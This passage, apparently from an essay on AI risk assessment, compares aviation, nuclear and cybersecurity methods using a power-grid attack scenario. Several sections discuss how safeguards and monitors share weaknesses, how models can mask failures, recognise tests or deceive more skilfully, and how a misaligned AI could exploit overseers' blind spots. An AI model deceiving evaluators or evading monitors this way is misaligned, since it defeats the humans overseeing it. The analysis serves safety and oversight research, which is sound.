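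The safeguards around a model do have failure rates. Suppose a filter on users' requests and a monitor that checks the agent's actions each miss 1 attack in 100. If they fail independently, about 1 of 10,000 test attacks should get past both. If 20 get past, the combined failure rate is 1 in 500 and the two safeguards share a weakness, perhaps because both are language models trained on similar text. An assessor should test safeguards together on the same attacks. The developer can then replace one of them with something that works differently, such as an access key that the agent never holds.

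### Engineers can list the ways it can fail

An airliner does one job in surroundings that engineers know well. Drug regulators have a similar advantage, according to *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025). Doctors already know what liver damage looks like and what it does to a patient, so the main question about a new drug is how often the drug will cause it. Advanced AI may cause kinds of harm that analysts have not thought of.

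Engineers in mature industries also overlook hazards. At Fukushima, they made wrong assumptions about tsunamis and about whether the backup generators could fail together. Downer (2010) calls such events "epistemic accidents", meaning accidents that come from mistaken engineering beliefs hidden in tests and calculations, and argues in *Anatomy of a Disaster* that they are unavoidable and more likely in highly innovative systems. Stricter reliability targets also require engineers to foresee rarer conditions. For at most one failure in 10,000 hours, they have to foresee conditions that arise about that often, and for one in 100,000 hours, conditions ten times as rare.

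The list of possible misuses is much longer for general-purpose AI, because what a model can do depends on how people prompt it and which tools they connect to it. Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations do not list possible misuses systematically.

Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good devised a way to estimate roughly how incomplete a list of incident types is. The assessor divides the number of types seen exactly once by the total number of incidents, which gives the approximate chance that the next incident will be of a new type. If a developer has recorded 40 incidents and 10 of them were the only one of their type, that chance is about 25 per cent. If it stays high as incidents accumulate, the list is far from complete. The estimate assumes that conditions stay the same and does not account for severity, so a low chance does not rule out a rare disaster.

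One response is to write more scenarios. Another is to add safeguards that work whatever the cause. For example, being able to restore power by hand helps a utility whether the blackout came from a criminal, an agent's mistake or something nobody had imagined.

### Failures show themselves

The former refinery engineer who wrote for MIRI calls a failure evident if it is obvious when it happens, like an airliner crash or a flat tyre on a moving car. A flat spare is a hidden failure, because the driver may not discover it until the spare is needed. Industry deals with hidden failures through inspections, such as the check every ten hours on the backup valve in the aircraft example.

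Jackson and colleagues point out that language models can fail in ways that mask the error in their output. For example, if a model misses a flaw in a utility's software, its report may look just like a report on software without flaws.

Training can make this worse. Developers sometimes test a model by staging a situation where deception would help it. If they then train the model to pass such tests, they reward honesty, but they also reward recognising tests or deceiving more skilfully. The engineer finds this terrifying because it turns visible failures into hidden ones.

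Keeping some staged situations out of training helps to show whether a model has only learned the tests. If deceptive answers fall from 10 to 1 per cent in the situations used for training, but only from 10 to 8 per cent in the others, the model has mostly learned the tests. A developer can also check its monitoring by planting known violations in the logs. If reviewers find 40 of 50, they miss about a fifth, so finding four real violations would suggest that about five took place. Violations that a capable model tries to hide are probably harder to catch than planted ones, so even the corrected figure may be too low.

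### Nobody adapts to defeat the safeguards

Unlike metal fatigue, people change their behaviour when engineers add a sensor. Airlines reinforced cockpit doors after the hijackings of September 2001. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot used such a door to lock out the captain, then flew the aircraft into a mountain. Aviation's failure probabilities leave out sabotage, and Feakins and colleagues note that engineers have historically treated safety and security as separate fields.

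Criminals who use AI agents also learn from their failures. Suppose a group makes 20 attempts to get past a safeguard. If each attempt independently has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 18 per cent. If the first attempt has a 1 per cent chance and the group learns enough from each failure to raise the next attempt's chance by one percentage point, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 90 per cent. Touzet and colleagues warn that a model which treats attacks as independent and identical will underestimate the risk for this reason.

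An AI system with goals of its own might adapt too. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that it could favour harmful actions that its overseers had not imagined and were not prepared to detect. If so, a published list of scenarios would help the system find such actions by showing what its overseers had already considered.

Cybersecurity is the closest comparison, since analysts there have little data on large losses and face opponents who respond. A common method, FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk), splits a risk into the frequency of attempts, the chance that one succeeds and the size of the loss. With 20 attempts a year, a 5 per cent chance of success and an average loss of 2 million dollars, the expected loss is 2 million dollars a year. Other tools score the severity of software flaws or catalogue attackers' techniques. Jackson and colleagues find all of these inadequate for AI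 because their designers assumed human attackers with fairly stable habits, and none of them shows how a particular AI ability opens a particular route to harm.

Security teams' working habits may be more useful than their formulas. These teams hire people to attack their own systems, fix what those people find, and plan for intruders who get in anyway. They also know that an average success rate means little against someone searching for exceptions. A filter that blocks 9,990 of 10,000 harmful requests lets ten through, and an attacker needs to find only one, which they can reuse.

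An assessor should record how long skilled attackers took to get past a safeguard. If the time drops from 40 hours to 4 between two rounds of testing and the safeguard has not changed, the attackers have adapted and the old likelihood estimate is out of date. Cybersecurity losses are frequent and mostly survivable, so companies can learn from them, but nobody can count on being able to do that after an AI catastrophe.

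### How aviation handles software

Aviation has long had to approve software even though it cannot usefully count software failures, so regulators do not ask for a failure probability. Manufacturers usually follow DO-178C, an industry standard that the FAA accepts. Under this standard, how rigorously software must be developed depends on the worst failure condition it could help to cause.

| Level | Worst failure condition | Objectives to meet | How thoroughly tests must exercise the code |
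|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Each condition in a decision must be shown to change the result by itself |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Each decision must go both ways |
| C | Major | 62 | Each statement must run |
| D | Minor | 26 | No requirement |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | No requirement |

An objective is something the manufacturer must achieve and document, such as showing that the code meets every requirement. At level A, 30 of the 71 objectives require someone other than the person who did the work to check it.

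As an example of the last column, suppose an alarm should sound if the wheels are up and the aircraft is either low or has its flaps set for landing. At level C, one test that triggers the alarm may be enough to run all the code. At level B, engineers also need a test in which the alarm stays silent. At level A, they need at least four tests to show that the wheels, the height and the flaps each affect the alarm independently.

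Other industries use similar scales. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes safety integrity levels that run from SIL 1, which might suit traffic lights, to SIL 4, which is for systems whose failure could be catastrophic. Higher levels typically require more redundancy, stricter testing and tighter limits on operation.

Meeting the DO-178C objectives does not produce a failure rate, and the software level depends on judging the severity of a failure correctly. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed and killed 346 people after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. The software worked as specified. Boeing had rated unwanted activation of the software as less than catastrophic, and the design let a single faulty sensor trigger it.

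### Do the software levels transfer to trained models?

Most of the code tests do not fit AI. The program that runs a neural network is short compared with the network itself, and it mainly multiplies the input by billions of stored numbers. Almost any input runs nearly all of that code, so a single question about the weather could satisfy level C's requirement that tests run every statement, without showing how the model would answer a criminal. Tracing requirements is also hard, because nobody can identify which stored numbers implement a requirement such as "do not help with attacks on power grids".

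The principle of matching effort to severity transfers better to AI. A developer could require complete records of training data, independent testing and longer red-teaming for uses where failure would be catastrophic, and much less for a tool that suggests recipes. Capability thresholds already work somewhat like this.

Choosing a level is harder for a general-purpose model because the same model may write birthday poems and operate software at a utility. DO-178C would assign the level for the worst failure the model could cause, so every capable model would need level A treatment, even for harmless uses. Aircraft designers avoid a similar problem by separating critical software from the rest so that a fault cannot spread. An AI developer could similarly offer most customers a restricted version without tools, though this works only while nobody can steal the full version or get around the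 restrictions.

Hayes and Skogstad reported in 2025 that aviation regulators in Europe and the United States allowed AI only in aircraft systems that were not safety-critical, and banned it from learning during flight. An aircraft may collect data as it flies, but the manufacturer can use the data to change the software only through further development and a new certification.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI applications by how much they leave to people. At level 1 the AI assists a human, and at level 2 the two work as a team. At level 3 the AI decides and acts, in some cases without allowing a human to override it. EASA expected levels 1 and 2 to begin arriving around the time of the report, and level 3 no earlier than 2035.

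The specialists disagreed about what certification could achieve. One compared a machine-learning component to a light bulb, because engineers need to know how well it performs even if they cannot explain each output. Another doubted that it made sense to certify in advance a system designed to keep changing. Freezing the model resolves that objection, but it does not address a third specialist's concern that each round of training can introduce new hazards. Several also worried about emergencies, because most flight data come from normal operation and a model may have been trained on few examples of the situations in which its advice would matter most.

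The restrictions work because an airline cannot legally install whatever it likes. A utility could adopt a similar rule to keep AI away from its controls. That would remove one way AI could cause a blackout, but it would not stop criminals from using their own AI agents to cause one.

### Writing disasters for underwriters

Carpenter and colleagues propose a way to deal with incomplete lists. One team writes a detailed story of a disaster that has never happened. A separate group of insurance underwriters estimates the disaster's yearly probability and the losses it would cause. An agency then adds the result to a running total that also covers real events, publishes the story and the estimates, and starts the next round.

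The model for this is a 2024 exercise in which the United States government's terrorism insurance programme asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb had spread radioactive caesium-137 from a particular street corner in Atlanta. The scenario specified the time, the amount of explosive and the wind, so that every insurer estimated losses for the same event.

The power-grid assessor could commission a story in which an agent tricks a supplier into shipping transformers with dangerous settings. If underwriters estimated a 1 in 2,000 chance per year and a loss of $20 billion, this scenario would add $10 million a year to the expected loss. The four-step attack, with a 1 in 1,000 chance per year and a loss of $15 billion, adds $15 million. An analyst who counted only past events would have missed both. Separating the writers from the underwriters also guards against panic, because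 an underwriter can give a frightening story a very low probability.

The terrorism exercise supports only half of this, because insurers had to estimate the losses from the attack but not its likelihood, which is the harder number to estimate for AI. Detailed scenarios are also hard to price. A bomb at a particular corner at 11 a.m. on a particular Tuesday has almost no chance of happening, so underwriters have to price the wider class of events it represents. Two underwriters may define that class differently, and classes from different scenarios may overlap.

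Carpenter and colleagues support the proposal with a mathematical model in which analysts who do not speculate underestimate the frequency of catastrophes. The result depends heavily on how they set up the comparison. They measure these analysts' error against the speculators' own estimate, and when they allow for errors in the estimated losses, they assume the errors average out to zero. If underwriters consistently overestimate the danger, each new story they add makes the total less accurate.

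They acknowledge several other limits. Estimates for imagined events cannot be corrected against real ones. Writers may favour dramatic stories or the kinds of danger they know best. One disaster can also set off others. Attackers and misaligned AI systems could read published stories, so some would have to stay secret, which makes them harder for outsiders to check. They also caution that a regulator should not impose the strictest possible rule just because someone has imagined the end of the world. The method is probably most useful for finding routes to disaster and safeguards against them, which can help even if the probability estimates are poor.

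### Absolute requirements

Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations and found that all five combine probabilistic estimates with absolute requirements, such as aviation's single-failure rule. They recommend the same combination for AI.

It is difficult to show that a model meets an absolute requirement. Engineers can tell from an aircraft's design whether one broken valve would disable it, but they cannot yet prove by inspecting a large model that it will never help an attacker. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into AI systems with components that people can understand and prove safe.

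Until then, absolute rules are easier to apply to the equipment around a model. A utility can wire a transformer's protective switch so that no remote command can disable it, and an engineer can check this by examining the wiring. The guarantee is limited to what the rule covers and holds only if the equipment matches the plan. A rule against internet access would not have prevented the break-ins during Anthropic's tests unless someone had checked the connection.

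### Safety cases and revision

A safety case combines the different kinds of evidence in one structured argument about a particular use. British nuclear regulators formally introduced the method in 1965. For the grid scenario, the main claim might be that releasing an agent will not give criminals substantial help in attacking utilities. Supporting claims would cover the model's abilities, the filters and the monitoring, each with evidence and an explanation of why the evidence supports the claim. The explanation matters because testers may fail to misuse the agent either because it is safe or because they lack skill.

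Feakins and colleagues argue that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but left out much of the practice. In established industries, engineers start a safety case when development begins and maintain it until the system is retired. AI safety cases mostly focus on the decision to release a finished model and rely on tests having found nothing dangerous. An aircraft engine is safe because of choices made throughout its design, and testing is one step among many. A comparable early choice for AI might be to leave certain material on weapons out of the training data.

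A safety case can also become what engineers call "paper safety", a document written to justify a decision already made. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. An official review later found that its safety case was full of errors and that the people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was safe. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt makes a related objection, that safety cases encourage bad reasoning and developers would do better to collect evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a proper safety case is to collect evidence about risks throughout development. Greenblatt's concern still applies to any company that writes its own safety case and wants to launch, so an outside reviewer should have the power to reject the case.

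Touzet and colleagues add that a safety case cannot replace a risk estimate, because it is not meant to cover every scenario or to estimate likelihood and severity. They would use the estimate as evidence in the safety case and revise it as tests and incidents provide new information.

A fixed timetable for reviewing risk estimates may be too slow for AI. If attackers' chance of success doubles every six months, an estimate reviewed once a year is too low by a factor of four just before the next review. It would be better to start a review whenever a new model, a new tool or an unfamiliar kind of incident undermines an assumption. With frequent revisions, though, a company under pressure can keep changing its assumptions until the result is convenient. Keeping the old versions and recording the reason for each change makes this easier to spot.

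### Should anyone still make the estimate?

The engineer in the MIRI essay concludes that traditional risk assessment methods "mostly fail" for the long-term effects of AI smarter than humans, because there are no past cases and no detailed causal model. The engineer also says that mature industries do not begin an operation if they cannot guarantee its safety at the required level, so on this view the lack of a reliable estimate is a reason to stop.

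Touzet and colleagues accept that the uncertainty is large, but they still want developers to estimate the risk so that people can compare scenarios and see where a safeguard would help most.

The two conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because even the engineer wants AI companies to publish their estimates of the risk that remains after safeguards. The main disagreement is about the burden of proof. Anyone who thinks a developer must demonstrate safety will treat an unreliable estimate as a failure to do so, but people who expect the work to continue regardless will prefer a rough estimate to none.

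How well the methods fit also depends on the kind of risk. In the grid scenario, an assessor can test the safeguards together, hire attackers and inspect the utility, so the methods still have some value even though several of their assumptions hold only partly. An AI more capable than its overseers could hide its failures and adapt to every safeguard at once, which would undermine the tests an assessor needs. The engineer's conclusion is stronger in that case, and no company should treat a low risk estimate as permission to proceed.

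A written estimate can still be useful as a record of what people believed. Suppose one developer publishes a range for the risk and states that it assumes the model cannot recognise tests, while another says only that the risk is acceptable. If researchers later show that both companies' models recognise tests, anyone can see that the first developer's range no longer holds. The second developer can keep calling the risk acceptable because it never said what that judgement depended on.
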